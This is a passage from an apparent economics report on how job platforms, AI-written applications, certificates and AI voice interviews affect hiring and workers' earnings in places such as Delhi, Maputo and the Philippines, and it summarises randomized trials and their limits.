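The usual way of testing software can therefore overstate a recommender's benefit. A company that tries a new recommender on 5% of its users would measure the effect at its best, and part or all of the gain could vanish when it switched everyone over. The same caution applies to Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), who found in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* that automatically generated suggestions had large positive effects on whether long-term unemployed people found stable jobs. The people who got the suggestions benefited, but a government can't infer from this what would happen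 if it gave them to everybody.

Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people it helps most. Recommending new occupations mainly helped people whose own occupations had poor prospects, while showing vacancy counts worked better for people in occupations where employers were short of workers.

### Jobs taken from other jobseekers

Displacement occurs when a program helps one person get a job that someone else would otherwise have gotten. The program's own records can't show this, because the person who missed out may never have had contact with it.

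In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied whether a French job-counseling program helped some job seekers at the expense of others. The program paid private agencies to counsel graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. A first lottery decided whether the agencies would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible graduates in each of 235 local labor markets. A second lottery picked the individuals. About a third of those offered help took it up.

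After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than other graduates in the same areas. In an ordinary trial, this would have been the only comparison, and the program would have looked successful. But the graduates in those areas who got no offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no program at all. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that most of the program's apparent effect came from worse outcomes for the graduates who got no offer.

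The second estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the losses did not clearly grow with the share of graduates offered help, though one would expect them to if displacement were the cause. However, the losses were larger where the labor market was weak and where graduates competed mostly with other graduates. The gains to those offered help were temporary, and Crépon and colleagues conclude that the program created a negligible number of jobs for its cost. The agencies earned 75% of their maximum fee from jobs that people found and kept, whether or not those jobs would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

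Other research is divided. Crépon and colleagues cite studies of a British youth program and an online labor marketplace that found little displacement, and a Danish study that found tentative evidence of substantial displacement. The effect seems to depend on whether employers create more jobs when applicants are easier to find, in which case helping one person need not hurt another.

None of these trials took place in a low-income city, so conclusions about Delhi or Maputo are inferences. The French pattern suggests that displacement would be worse there, since jobs are scarce and employers fill them quickly. In the Ethiopian factories that had far more qualified applicants than jobs, a lottery could change who was hired but not how many. But a displaced worker in such a city may soon find other informal work, which would reduce the loss, and households may hire cleaners more often if finding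 one gets easier. Crowding also isn't inevitable, since extra applications kept their value on a job platform in Pakistan.

### Applications written by AI

Chatbots have made it much easier to apply for jobs that ask for something in writing. The August 2025 blog post *Congestion in online labor markets* quoted a Wall Street Journal column on companies flooded with poor and sometimes fraudulent applications. Some had gone back to newspaper adverts or moved to specialist job boards. Others relied more on references, or made their forms so tedious that only serious candidates would finish them. The column is a journalist's account of what some companies were doing, and it doesn't measure how many applications come from AI or how they affect hiring.

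Arnosti and colleagues' model suggests that where workers outnumber jobs, making it easier to apply leads to more applications but leaves workers no better off. Where jobs are plentiful, it can lead employers to stop reading applications. But AI also makes applications easier to read, which works in the opposite direction, and the model doesn't show which effect will be larger. The model also assumes that employers can tell from an application whether the person suits the job, which is harder when a chatbot wrote it.

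The companies' remedies put much of the burden on honest applicants. A tedious form discourages applications as a fee would, but raises no money, and it is hardest on people who read slowly or apply from a cheap phone. The software that writes cover letters can probably fill in the form too. Going back to references shuts out newcomers, whom nobody can yet recommend.

A cap on applications should hold up better against automation, since a worker limited to five a week gains little from software that could send five hundred. So should signals of interest that a worker can attach to only a few applications. Both depend on the platform limiting each person to one account, but checking identities to enforce that limit could exclude workers who lack documents or share a phone.

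## Signals, generated text and AI interviews

A cap on applications shortens an employer's list, but the employer still has to work out who on it can do the job. A bricklayer in Delhi may have fifteen years of experience and no record of it because contractors paid him in cash. He needs a signal, which is an action or document that gives the other side information about skill or interest.

### What makes a signal credible

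Anyone can claim to be a good electrician, so clients have little reason to believe the claim. A signal is more convincing if a weak electrician would find it too difficult or expensive to send, if each worker can send only a few, or if somebody independent has checked it.

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in 1973. Suppose a client posts a description of an electrical fault. A skilled electrician can write a reply that deals with it in ten minutes, while an unskilled one has to look everything up and needs an hour. If their time is worth 60 rupees an hour, the reply costs the skilled electrician 10 rupees and the unskilled one 60. If a good reply adds 30 rupees to a worker's expected earnings, only the skilled electrician gains by writing one, and the client can tell the two apart because the benefit lies between the two costs.

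If both electricians have a chatbot that writes the reply in one minute, sending it costs each of them one rupee. Both therefore send it, and the client learns nothing from it. Neither can safely stop, because a worker who sends a generic reply would look worse than everyone else.

A certificate from a supervised test should remain more reliable, since workers can't use a chatbot to answer the questions. But someone has to pay for the test, and employers have to trust whoever ran it.

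### Certificates and reference letters

Caria and colleagues review several experiments that gave jobseekers this kind of evidence. In Addis Ababa, Abebe and coauthors (2021) offered young people a workshop on job applications and certified their results in reasoning, reading, mathematics and a sample work task. A year later, they were more likely to have formal work and open-ended contracts, although they had not searched harder. After four years, they earned 25% more than the control group. Transport subsidies in the same study had shorter-lived effects, which suggests that proving one's skills was the more lasting problem. The workshop and the certificate were offered together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

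In South Africa, Carranza and coauthors (2022) tested jobseekers on communication, concept formation, focus, grit, numeracy and planning. Some received their results on a branded certificate that they could show to employers. Others received the same information on a sheet without their name or any branding, so it was little use as proof. Both groups did better than jobseekers who received nothing, but the certificate raised employment, earnings, wages and job quality significantly more. Employers and jobseekers had evidently both lacked information about the jobseekers' abilities.

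Kiss and coauthors (2023) found more evidence of the second problem among similar jobseekers. Many were wrong about which of their skills was strongest compared with other people's. Once they knew their skill assessment results, they applied more often to jobs that needed their strongest skill and earned more, even without a certificate to show anyone. A platform could give jobseekers these results quite cheaply.

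Reference letters from former employers are cheaper still, though only people who have had an employer can get one. Abel and coauthors (2020) encouraged South African jobseekers to get these letters. Three months later, women's employment was 5.9 percentage points higher than the 11.7% in the control group, an increase of about half. For men and women together, the estimated effect was sizable but could have been due to chance.

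In Uganda, Bassi and Nansamba (2022) brought firms and jobseekers together at a matching workshop and gave some randomly chosen pairs a certificate of the worker's soft skills. It covered communication, willingness to help others, trustworthiness, creativity and attendance. Managers who saw a certificate thought better of the worker, especially if the worker was more skilled, and the more able managers became more likely to hire from the workshop. The jobseekers' expected earnings and chances of employment also rose. Because both sides saw the certificate, the experiment can't separate what employers learned from what workers learned.

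Kreft (2023) combined the results of such experiments and estimated that providing information about skills raises employment by about three percentage points. The effect on earnings is less certain. The gains seem largest for disadvantaged groups who start with weaker signals, which is encouraging for informal workers. However, the main studies mostly cover young people looking for jobs with firms, not tradespeople looking for clients.

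### When many applicants have a certificate

Some of a certificate's value comes from other applicants not having one. Carranza and coauthors also sent employers applications on behalf of disadvantaged jobseekers and randomly included certificates with some of the applications. Employers were more likely to interview an applicant with a certificate, but the advantage shrank when more of the applicants had one.

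As with the Danish job-search advice, a trial that certifies only a few workers could therefore overstate the effect of certifying everyone. With everyone certified, employers could still choose better, and they might hire sooner or more often if they trusted the certificates.

Widespread certificates may also hurt people with poor results. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and employers at first assume that anyone without a certificate is average. Everyone who scored above 50 then has a reason to show their result. Those who hide theirs now average 25, so everyone above 25 has a reason to show theirs too, and so on until employers assume that anyone hiding a score has a very low one. This inference is weaker while certificates are rare, because a worker without one may never have taken the test.

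Most existing studies have not found that poor results harm people. Caria and colleagues suggest that employers may use certificates more to see what kind of work suits someone than to rank applicants. They add that this might not continue if everyone had a certificate. A platform could protect weaker workers somewhat by certifying several skills and letting each person show only their best ones, as long as employers don't infer too much from the skills left out.

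### Signals of interest

An employer also wants to know who would accept an offer. The American Economic Association lets each new economist on the academic job market send a signal of interest to at most two employers. Employers would ignore the signals if each candidate could send two hundred. Coles and coauthors described the scheme in 2010 and found signs that a signal improved a candidate's chance of an interview. Signals are probably most useful to a college that likes a candidate but assumes she will go somewhere more famous.

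Employers can signal too. Horton, Johari and Kircher tested this in an online labor market by letting employers state whether they wanted inexpensive workers, very experienced ones or something in between. Workers used the statements to decide where to apply, and they asked for more money from employers who wanted experience. A client in Maputo who asks for a very experienced plumber should therefore expect a higher quote. This helps keep the statements honest even though they are free to make, because employers who exaggerate the experience they want get more expensive applicants, while those who pretend to want cheap work get less experienced ones.

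Commercial recruiting sites have started to copy the economists. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025) quotes a Business Insider article by Aki Ito about Dream Job, a feature from the hiring software company Greenhouse. It lets jobseekers mark one application a month as the job they especially want. The average opening at Greenhouse's clients received 242 applications in a recent quarter, nearly three times as many as in 2017. Employers have been five times as likely to hire Dream Job applicants as ordinary ones.

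The signal may not cause most of that difference. People presumably choose a job that suits them and prepare the application carefully, so they would have done better anyway. To measure the signal's effect, an experiment would have to hide some signals from employers at random. Even if the signal does help the people who send it, it could do so mostly by displacing other applicants. LinkedIn offers a similar signal, called Top Choice, to paying members, so that signal partly shows who can afford a subscription.

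These schemes suit markets where workers care which job they get. A day laborer who would take any job that morning has no preference to signal. A plumber on Biscate could still use a limited signal to mark the days when he is sure to answer his phone.

### When a chatbot writes the application

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to Spence's kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for one-off jobs with short proposals. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

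Before chatbots became common, a more tailored proposal usually meant that the freelancer had put in more effort, and it predicted that the job would go well. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised the freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that had taken less effort tended to be more tailored.

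Galdin and Silbert then used data from before the change to simulate a market where proposals carry no information. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability are hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth are hired 14% more often. Wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers are very slightly better off, because lower wages more than make up for hiring less able people. A platform that tracked only hires would record a fall of 1.5% and could easily miss the change in who gets the work.

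The simulation is an extreme case, since real proposals probably still contain some information. It also leaves out everything else that AI changes about coding jobs.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how employers on Freelancer.com responded when the platform introduced a cover-letter tool. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on work histories, which hurts newcomers because they have none. This change may not help employers much either, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that freelancers' observable traits, such as their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed.

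Writing help can also improve matching. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labor market and gave some of them software that improved the writing in their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to be hired, with no sign that employers were less satisfied afterwards.

The two results are compatible if employers use writing both to understand what a worker can do and to judge how much effort he made. A clear résumé helps with the first, and correcting its spelling doesn't invent any experience. A tailored proposal was useful partly because it took effort, which a chatbot removes. A good carpenter who writes poorly, or in a second language, could gain a lot from help with his résumé but still lose when chatbots write proposals, if clients used to notice that he had read their posts carefully.

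### More job posts with few extra hires

Writing a job post also takes effort, which shows that an employer is fairly serious about hiring. In another experiment, *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton offered employers an AI-written first draft. Employers posted more jobs, but the additional posts did not produce additional hires.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Sixty employers are willing to write their own posts, and 30 of them hire someone. With free drafts, another 20 employers post a job because it takes only a minute, and just one of them hires. The platform now has a third more posts but only 3% more hires. If each new post attracts 20 applications, jobseekers send 400 more applications for one more hire.

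A platform that charges per post would earn a third more from this, and one that counts applications would also appear to be growing. A small deposit could discourage casual posts. The platform would refund it once the employer hired someone or told applicants why the job was no longer available.

### An AI interview from call to decision

Employers who can't trust written applications can interview applicants instead. Interviews used to be expensive, but software can now conduct them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes in detail how this works at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-center staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms.

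An applicant first fills in a short form online or walks into a recruitment office. For online applicants, an algorithm scores how much detail the form contains, and the company drops anyone below a threshold. The others get an invitation by phone, text or email.

When the call begins, the AI agent says that it is an AI and that a human recruiter will make the decision. Speech-recognition software turns the applicant's answers into text, a language model chooses the next question, and a third program speaks it. The agent follows the same guide as human recruiters, with up to 14 topics. It first asks where the applicant lives and whether she can work changing shifts, then asks about her goals, experience and education. Finally, it describes the job and takes her questions. A full interview lasts 10 to 20 minutes.

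She then spends about half an hour on a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and rates the interview from one to three. The recruiter considers her experience, her spoken English, how likely she is to leave soon, and whether her pay expectations fit the job. If she is good enough and there is a suitable opening, she gets an offer. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian says that applicants interviewed by AI never speak to a human before this decision.

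An agent that asks tens of thousands of people about pay collects something close to the reservation wages of a whole local workforce, which an employer could use to offer lower pay. Nothing suggests that PSG did this.

### The experiment in the Philippines

Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with the AI agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups.

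| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers, and only 13% had predicted better retention.

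The gain in retention came from hiring more people. Among those who started work, 82% in both groups were still there after a month, which suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards to hire more people in the AI group. The Chicago Booth Review article *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives a 6% advantage in retention among people who accepted an offer and started. In the paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

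The transcripts point to a likely reason for the additional offers. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the humans', and human recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did. Applicants interviewed by AI may therefore have had more chances to say something in their favor. But recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they may have judged recordings more kindly than their own conversations. They rated AI interviews slightly higher, but gave those ratings less weight and the language test more.

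A revised version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Zhao and Wei's *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the company had productivity records for only some of the hires.

Most applicants did not seem to mind the software. Both groups rated their experience about the same and accepted offers at similar rates, although applicants found the AI less natural. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and another 7% because the system failed. The AI group did better even with these interviews included in its results.

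Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the agent was available at any hour. The company's procedure may also have encouraged it: the AI agent called people who didn't reply to the invitation, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Applicants who picked the AI had somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English against 3.37 for those who picked a human. If recruiters elsewhere learned to treat picking the AI as a sign of weakness, applicants could no longer choose freely.

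The company's savings were uncertain. Interviews happened sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them. Online applicants who were hired after an AI interview typically started 22 days after applying, compared with 19 days for those hired after a human interview. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. At the lowest AI price, a company would recover a $10,000 setup cost after about 8,500 interviews. At the highest, it would never recover it. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

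These were formal jobs for people who speak English well, in an industry that is always hiring. PSG made an offer to nearly anyone who was good enough, so better interviews could lead to more hires. AI interviews would not increase hiring at a warehouse with fifty posts, though they could change who got the jobs.

### Voice recruiters for frontline jobs in India

Indian companies already use voice agents to recruit delivery riders, shop assistants and warehouse staff. Vahan's agent guides candidates from finding a job to their first days in it, according to NITI Aayog's *Voice AI at Scale*, a page updated in May 2026. On another page, NITI Aayog reports that AI handles 80–90% of Vahan's recruitment process, that more than 500,000 people a year find work through it, and that the company aims for over 1.2 million placements in the next twelve months.

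The job app apna has an AI calling agent that starts phoning candidates as soon as an employer posts a job. It can hold more than 10,000 conversations at once in Hindi, English and regional languages, as Vardhan reports in *Apna launches AI Calling Agent to cut hiring time by half*. The company claims to reach over 80% of the people it calls, compared with 30% for human callers.

A third company, Hunar, advertises on its website, *AI HRs for frontline workforce management*, that its agents halved one delivery client's cost per hire and screened 1.3 million candidates for a diagnostics company. CIOL's *How Hunar.ai Is Transforming HR With Self-Serve Voice AI* says that a conversation costs less than the equivalent human labor in India. If so, prices in India are lower than some in the Philippine estimates. Deccan Chronicle's *Haf.vc Invests Rs 3 Cr In Hunar.AI* (2026) reports a new investment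 of 30 million rupees in October.

It is harder to find out what clients pay for. Employers buy apna's calling agent with credits, so apna's revenue depends on how much they use it. Vahan mainly publishes placement results, while Hunar's published results include conversion rates and cost per hire. Contracts that based payment on those results would have the same weaknesses as any placement count, and payment per call would give a company even less reason to care who gets the job.

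The published figures come from the companies or from government pages that promote their work, and none has a comparison group. They don't show what the workers earned, how long they stayed or what they would otherwise have done. Hunar's website also lists "70% pre-filtered by AI HRs" for the diagnostics company, which could mean that the software rejected 70% of candidates or only that it assessed them before a person did.

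Mistaken rejections are especially hard to detect. An employer notices a bad hire, but never meets the good driver whom the software rejected because a passing truck drowned out his answers. Speech recognition may also make more errors with strong accents or mixed languages. A company could estimate how often it wrongly rejects people by sending a small random sample of rejected candidates to human recruiters and counting how many they would have hired. It would also need to check whether the errors fall more heavily on women or some castes.

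### Who gains when screening gets cheaper

When a recruiter conducts interviews, each hour of an applicant's time also takes an hour of the recruiter's, so the employer has a reason to interview only applicants with a reasonable chance of being hired. An AI agent can conduct interviews without a recruiter, so an employer can ask every applicant to interview and ignore most of the results.

AI interviews can take up much of applicants' time, as two experiments with applicants for junior technical jobs show. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports both experiments, which took place on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In the first, the platform invited all 4,323 applicants for four advertised positions to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,108 who completed it spent a total of 550 to 740 hours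 on it.

Employers benefited from the AI's report. In one experiment, some recruiters saw the report, while others saw only résumés and an automated résumé score. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know how they had been selected, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. A second experiment, in an ordinary hiring process, found a similar gain, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

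About three-quarters of the people invited in each experiment never completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues think those who did were more motivated to find a job, which would make completing the interview a signal of interest because it takes effort. But it also takes half an hour of quiet and a good connection, which are easy to find for a student with a laptop and difficult for a domestic worker who shares a room and pays for data. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-assessed recorded interviews on American technology applicants. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring the interview cut the share who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among women and the most qualified.

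In the Philippines, the AI interview replaced a human interview that applicants would have had to do anyway, so it added little to the burden of applying. The micro1 interview was an extra step. Employers who add AI interviews to an existing process will probably see more of the pattern seen with micro1.

AI interviews could still help newcomers. Given one junior candidate who passed the final interview and one who failed, a model using ordinary information about them ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time in micro1's past data. Adding the AI's report raised this to 79%, a much larger improvement than for experienced candidates. A spoken interview could also help a skilled welder who has never written a résumé, if it works in his language. Interviews can also uncover false claims. In the second experiment, about a fifth of the people who completed the interview had listed a required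 skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

Workers would gain more if one interview counted with many employers. A jobseeker who applies to ten companies, each requiring a 40-minute AI interview, spends almost seven hours in interviews. If she could take one interview and share the result, it would work much like the South African certificates, which helped people more when they could show them to employers. A recruiter that has paid for an interview has little reason to let her take the result to a competitor, so a public employment service may have to offer the interview instead. She would also need a way to retake it if the call dropped.

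## How workers respond to a job platform: expectations, effort and earnings

Certificates and interviews change what employers know about workers, but joining a platform also changes what workers expect. They may search harder, wait for a better offer or turn down work they would otherwise have taken. A platform can easily count the extra searching, but it has no record of the jobs they decline elsewhere. Use of the platform can therefore grow while its users earn the same as before or less.

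### When waiting looks worthwhile

Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s with a model in which a worker gets one wage offer at a time and either takes it or waits for the next. Her reservation wage, the lowest she will accept, rises if she expects better offers. It falls as time passes, because she has fewer months left to benefit from a better job.

Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder (2023), in *How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?*, added a job platform to this model. The platform brings a second offer each period, which may be good or bad, and the worker doesn't know how often it will be good. At first she thinks every rate equally likely, so she expects a good offer half the time. After t bad offers in a row, she puts the chance that the next one is good at

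1 / (t + 2)

This is a third after one bad offer and a quarter after two.

Suppose a graduate planning her next twelve months can always find a job at 9,000 rupees a month, but hopes the platform will offer her one at 12,000. Starting the ordinary job today would earn her 108,000 rupees over the year. If she waits a month, she has an even chance of earning 12,000 or 9,000 a month for the remaining eleven months, for an average total of 115,500, so she waits. After one bad offer she waits again. After the second she takes the ordinary job, having given up 18,000 rupees.

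If the platform instead sends her nothing and she keeps believing that the odds are even, she will wait five months and give up 45,000 rupees. Bad offers were useful to her because she learned from them that she should stop waiting.

### An Indian platform that reduced employment

Kelley and colleagues tested this reasoning with Job Shikari, an Indian platform that charged employers to send job adverts to workers by text message. The experiment ran from April 2015 to September 2016 and covered 2,662 recent graduates of 168 vocational training institutes. Almost nine in ten were men, and their average age was about 24. They said they would not work for less than about 12,000 rupees a month, roughly 20% more than those with jobs were earning.

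A lottery assigned 30% of the graduates to a control group that the platform never contacted. Another 40%, the registered group, agreed to have their details uploaded and got a welcome message. The remaining 30%, the priority group, got the same message, but the platform also put them at the top of its lists without telling them. The registered group received an average of 1.6 job adverts each, and the priority group received 19. A typical advert offered data entry work in Delhi at 11,500 rupees a month and gave a number to call.

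Registration reduced employment by 9.2 percentage points, from 30% in the control group. The fall in the priority group was only 4.4 points and significant only at the 10% level. (The paper's main text gives this fall as 4.8 points, but in its results table that figure is the difference between the priority and registered groups.) An earlier draft, *How do Online Job Portals affect Employment and Job Search?* (Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder, 2020), also estimated earnings, counting people without work as earning nothing. Registration lowered earnings by about 1,146 rupees a month, a third of the control group's average of 3,369.

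Reservation wages moved in the direction the model predicts. They rose by 3.1% in the registered group, which could be due to chance, and by 7.7% among people who were looking for work at every survey, which probably isn't. In the priority group, reservation wages were close to the control group's level, and graduates became more pessimistic about finding a job that paid 10,000 rupees.

The recovery in the priority group came from the southwestern zone, where priority graduates received only about four adverts each but were 8.9 percentage points more likely to be working than registered graduates. In and around Delhi, priority graduates received 57 adverts each, yet they were no more likely to be working than registered ones. Most of the advertised jobs were in Delhi, over 500 kilometers from the southwestern zone, and the zone's priority graduates did not become noticeably more likely to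 live in a city. Kelley and colleagues conclude that these graduates learned from the adverts not to expect a nearby job from the platform, so they took other work. They were also older, poorer and more often married than the graduates in Delhi, and so less able to wait for a better job.

The fall in employment of almost a third is surprisingly large for a welcome message and one or two adverts, and the measured rise in reservation wages is too small to account for it. Kelley and colleagues suspect that their survey measured reservation wages poorly. They did not publish an analysis plan in advance, and they had lost touch with 29% of the graduates by the last survey, though at similar rates in all three groups. They also warn that their employment question may have missed casual self-employment. A graduate who refused an office job and repaired phones for neighbors instead might have told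 the interviewer that he wasn't working.

### Costly error or reasonable waiting

A fall in employment doesn't prove that workers are worse off. A graduate who turns down 9,000 rupees a month because he is likely to get 12,000 soon is making a sensible choice, but a survey taken while he waits will count him as unemployed. A good platform should make workers choosier because it gives them better alternatives. They benefit if they later earn enough extra to make up for the wages they lost while waiting.

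Graduates registered with Job Shikari who worked apparently earned no more than those in the control group. Kelley and colleagues found little sign that the platform had led to many hires, although they avoided asking about this directly so that graduates would not connect the survey with the platform. The graduates' hopes had been too high from the start, since most wanted more than the typical wage of employed graduates in their region and trade. Those who learned most about the platform's jobs also worked more than those who learned little. These findings suggest that graduates made a costly mistake by expecting too much from the platform.

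But a new graduate can't know whether an unfamiliar platform is any good, and the worker in the model reasons correctly. The older graduates, who probably had the most to lose by waiting, went back to work soonest, as we would expect if they were weighing that loss against the hope of a better job. The study also ended after about a year, too early to show whether some of those who waited eventually found better jobs.

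Workers' hopes can be reasonable at first and still lead to lost earnings. The two readings differ more over the remedy. If people waited because they misjudged the platform, better information would have helped them, and the priority group's partial recovery supports that. The graduates in Delhi fit this explanation less well, since they had the most information but showed no recovery. A steady supply of adverts for jobs in their own city may have kept their hopes up, or they may have been young and well supported enough to keep waiting.

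Kelley and colleagues think other platforms could have the same problem. Employers pay for help with vacancies they can't easily fill, and when a low-skill job is hard to fill, the usual reason is low pay or unpleasant conditions. Jobs on a platform that charges employers may therefore be worse than average, and someone new to the platform has no reason to suspect this.

### Why users look better off than they are

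Biscate, the Mozambican platform for odd jobs, has a sister site, Emprego, that lists formal vacancies. Jones and Sen (2022), in *Labour Market Effects of Digital Matching Platforms*, studied both sites with 1,357 technical-college graduates. On 30 March 2020 they randomly invited 406 of them to join Biscate and 378 to join Emprego by text message, and they surveyed all the graduates until November.

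Graduates invited to the platforms by lottery were no more likely to have paid work than those who were not invited, and their incomes were about the same. Users of either platform earned about 65% more than similar graduates who did not use it, so simply comparing users with non-users would have made the platforms look excellent.

Comparing users with non-users can mislead because people choose whether to join. In a hypothetical labor market, half of all graduates are well connected and earn 6,000 meticais a month, while the rest earn 3,000. If 80% of the well-connected graduates and 20% of the others join a platform, users will earn 5,400 on average and non-users 3,600. Users earn 50% more even though the platform has had no effect on anyone's earnings. Jones and Sen adjusted for gender, college location, course type and previous work experience, but no survey measures everything that affects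 both whether graduates join a platform and whether they find work.

Graduates invited to Biscate were four percentage points more likely to be looking for work than those in the control group. In the control group, 59% were satisfied with their lives. That share was three points lower among graduates invited to Biscate and five points lower among those invited to Emprego. Jones and Sen suggest that the platforms raised hopes that a weak job market then disappointed.

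Chance probably accounts for some of the fall in satisfaction measured for Emprego. The invitation increased use of the site by only about seven percentage points. If the fall came entirely from the people who joined because of the invitation, the share of them who were satisfied must have dropped by 60 to 72 points, more than the share of the control group that was satisfied.

The finding of no effect on employment also has limits. According to Jones and Sen's (2023) slides, *Gendered effects of digital jobs matching platforms*, 36% of the control group had used Emprego by the last survey without any invitation, compared with 48% of those invited, so the experiment was a weak test of that site. It was a better test of Biscate, which 9% of the control group and 57% of those invited had used. Even so, the estimated effect on paid work for people who joined Biscate because of the message was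 about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The experiment rules out a large average benefit from the invitation, but not a moderate benefit or harm to the people who responded to it.

The findings on who gained changed between versions. In the 2022 working paper, an invitation to Biscate raised the rate of paid work among women trained in manual trades by 11 percentage points, from about 20%, and raised their earnings by more than half. In the 2025 journal version, *The gendered impact of digital jobs platforms*, the average man gains moderately from using the platforms and women don't. Women who joined because of an invitation report higher reservation wages and less job search, whereas in the working paper women invited to Biscate spent more time searching.

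The slides, which date from between the two versions, help explain the change. Jones and Sen had begun to combine nine employment measures into one score and to give more weight to people who seemed likely to respond to an invitation. With that weighting, only men gained significantly. In a plain comparison of invited and uninvited graduates, the difference between men and women was not significant. The slides still report gains on Biscate for women with manual training, who made up less than a fifth of the sample. The average result is near zero in every version, but the findings about men and women depend on the method and the subgroup.

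### When more applications did bring more interviews

An experiment in Lahore tested a smaller change, in how people start an application. Vyborny and colleagues worked with Job Talash, a platform that texted its users each month about vacancies that suited them. Its 9,838 users came from a citywide household survey, so they included people with little schooling and people who weren't looking for work. All could apply by phoning the platform, and a randomly chosen half also received a call asking whether they wanted to apply.

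The calls raised the share of suggested vacancies that people applied for from 0.2% to 1.5%. The extra applications led to interviews almost as often as applications made without a call (5.9% against 6.3%), even though people presumably apply to their best prospects first. Interviews rose from about one to nine for every 10,000 suggestions. The result was similar when Vyborny and colleagues gave more weight to interviews for jobs with better pay, hours and commutes.

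Their explanation is that starting an application takes mental effort, and that this effort varies from week to week. Someone with a sick child may apply for nothing that month, even if an excellent vacancy comes up. A call makes it easier to start, so some of the extra applications go to jobs that people would have regretted missing. In separate experiments, reducing the money or time needed to apply made little difference. When people were encouraged to apply more or less at random, their extra applications were much weaker, which suggests that the calls worked because users still chose where to apply.

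In Lahore, the number of applications was a fairly good guide to the number of interviews. Whether the interviews led to jobs or better pay is unknown, and each one takes time and usually a bus fare. Users who faced more competition from people who had received calls were no less likely to get interviews. But most of the firms' applicants came from outside the platform, so any harm to other jobseekers would have been hard to detect.

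### Two trials in Delhi

DP-WEE's *Job Search Behavior and Labor Market Outcomes of Urban Youth* (2025) reports a trial that ran from 2023 to the end of 2024 with 3,391 people in Delhi. DP-WEE is a research program on digital platforms and women's work. Its staff visited homes in randomly chosen neighborhoods, explained a large platform for jobs such as delivery, retail and data entry, and helped people register. They then sent up to six phone messages, which were general in some neighborhoods and tailored to each person's education and preferences in others. People in the control neighborhoods got neither visits nor messages.

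About 65% of the people who were offered help registered, and applications on the platform had risen by about 60% by the sixth message. Employment did not change significantly for men, for women or overall. A year later, men were searching 6.6% less overall and 12.5% less online than men in the control group. Women's online search was 16.3% higher.

In Delhi, the messages seem to have lowered expectations. At the start, men overestimated monthly pay in salaried jobs by about 7,100 rupees and women by about 6,000, compared with the platform's listings. After tailored messages, fewer people said they had their ideal job or were working toward it, and men expected smaller pay rises from such a job. At Job Shikari, lower expectations had led some graduates to return to work. In Delhi, young men who received tailored messages were five or six percentage points more likely to stay in education.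 That may serve them better than a poor job would, but the trial was too short to show it.

Women who received tailored messages earned about 30% more than women who received general ones between the ninth and eleventh months, and more of them had salaried work. These results are encouraging but tentative, because they are significant only at the 10% level and DP-WEE tested so many outcomes, months and subgroups that some differences of this size would appear by chance.

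Job satisfaction also rose with tailored messages. Workers may have found better jobs, or they may have lowered their expectations and become happier with the jobs they already had. Satisfaction can therefore be a misleading target too, since a platform could raise it by persuading workers that nothing better is available.

In another Delhi experiment, Afridi, Dhillon and colleagues (2022, *Social Networks, Gender Norms and Women's Labor Supply*) offered a neighborhood job platform either to married couples alone or to couples together with the wife's friends and acquaintances. Wives in both groups were no more likely to be working a year later. Where the wife's network also got the offer, however, more wives became self-employed at home, and husbands worked and earned more, a gain that data on the wives alone would not have shown. They attribute these results to women's social networks reinforcing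 conservative views about women working outside the home.

### Training that raised employment

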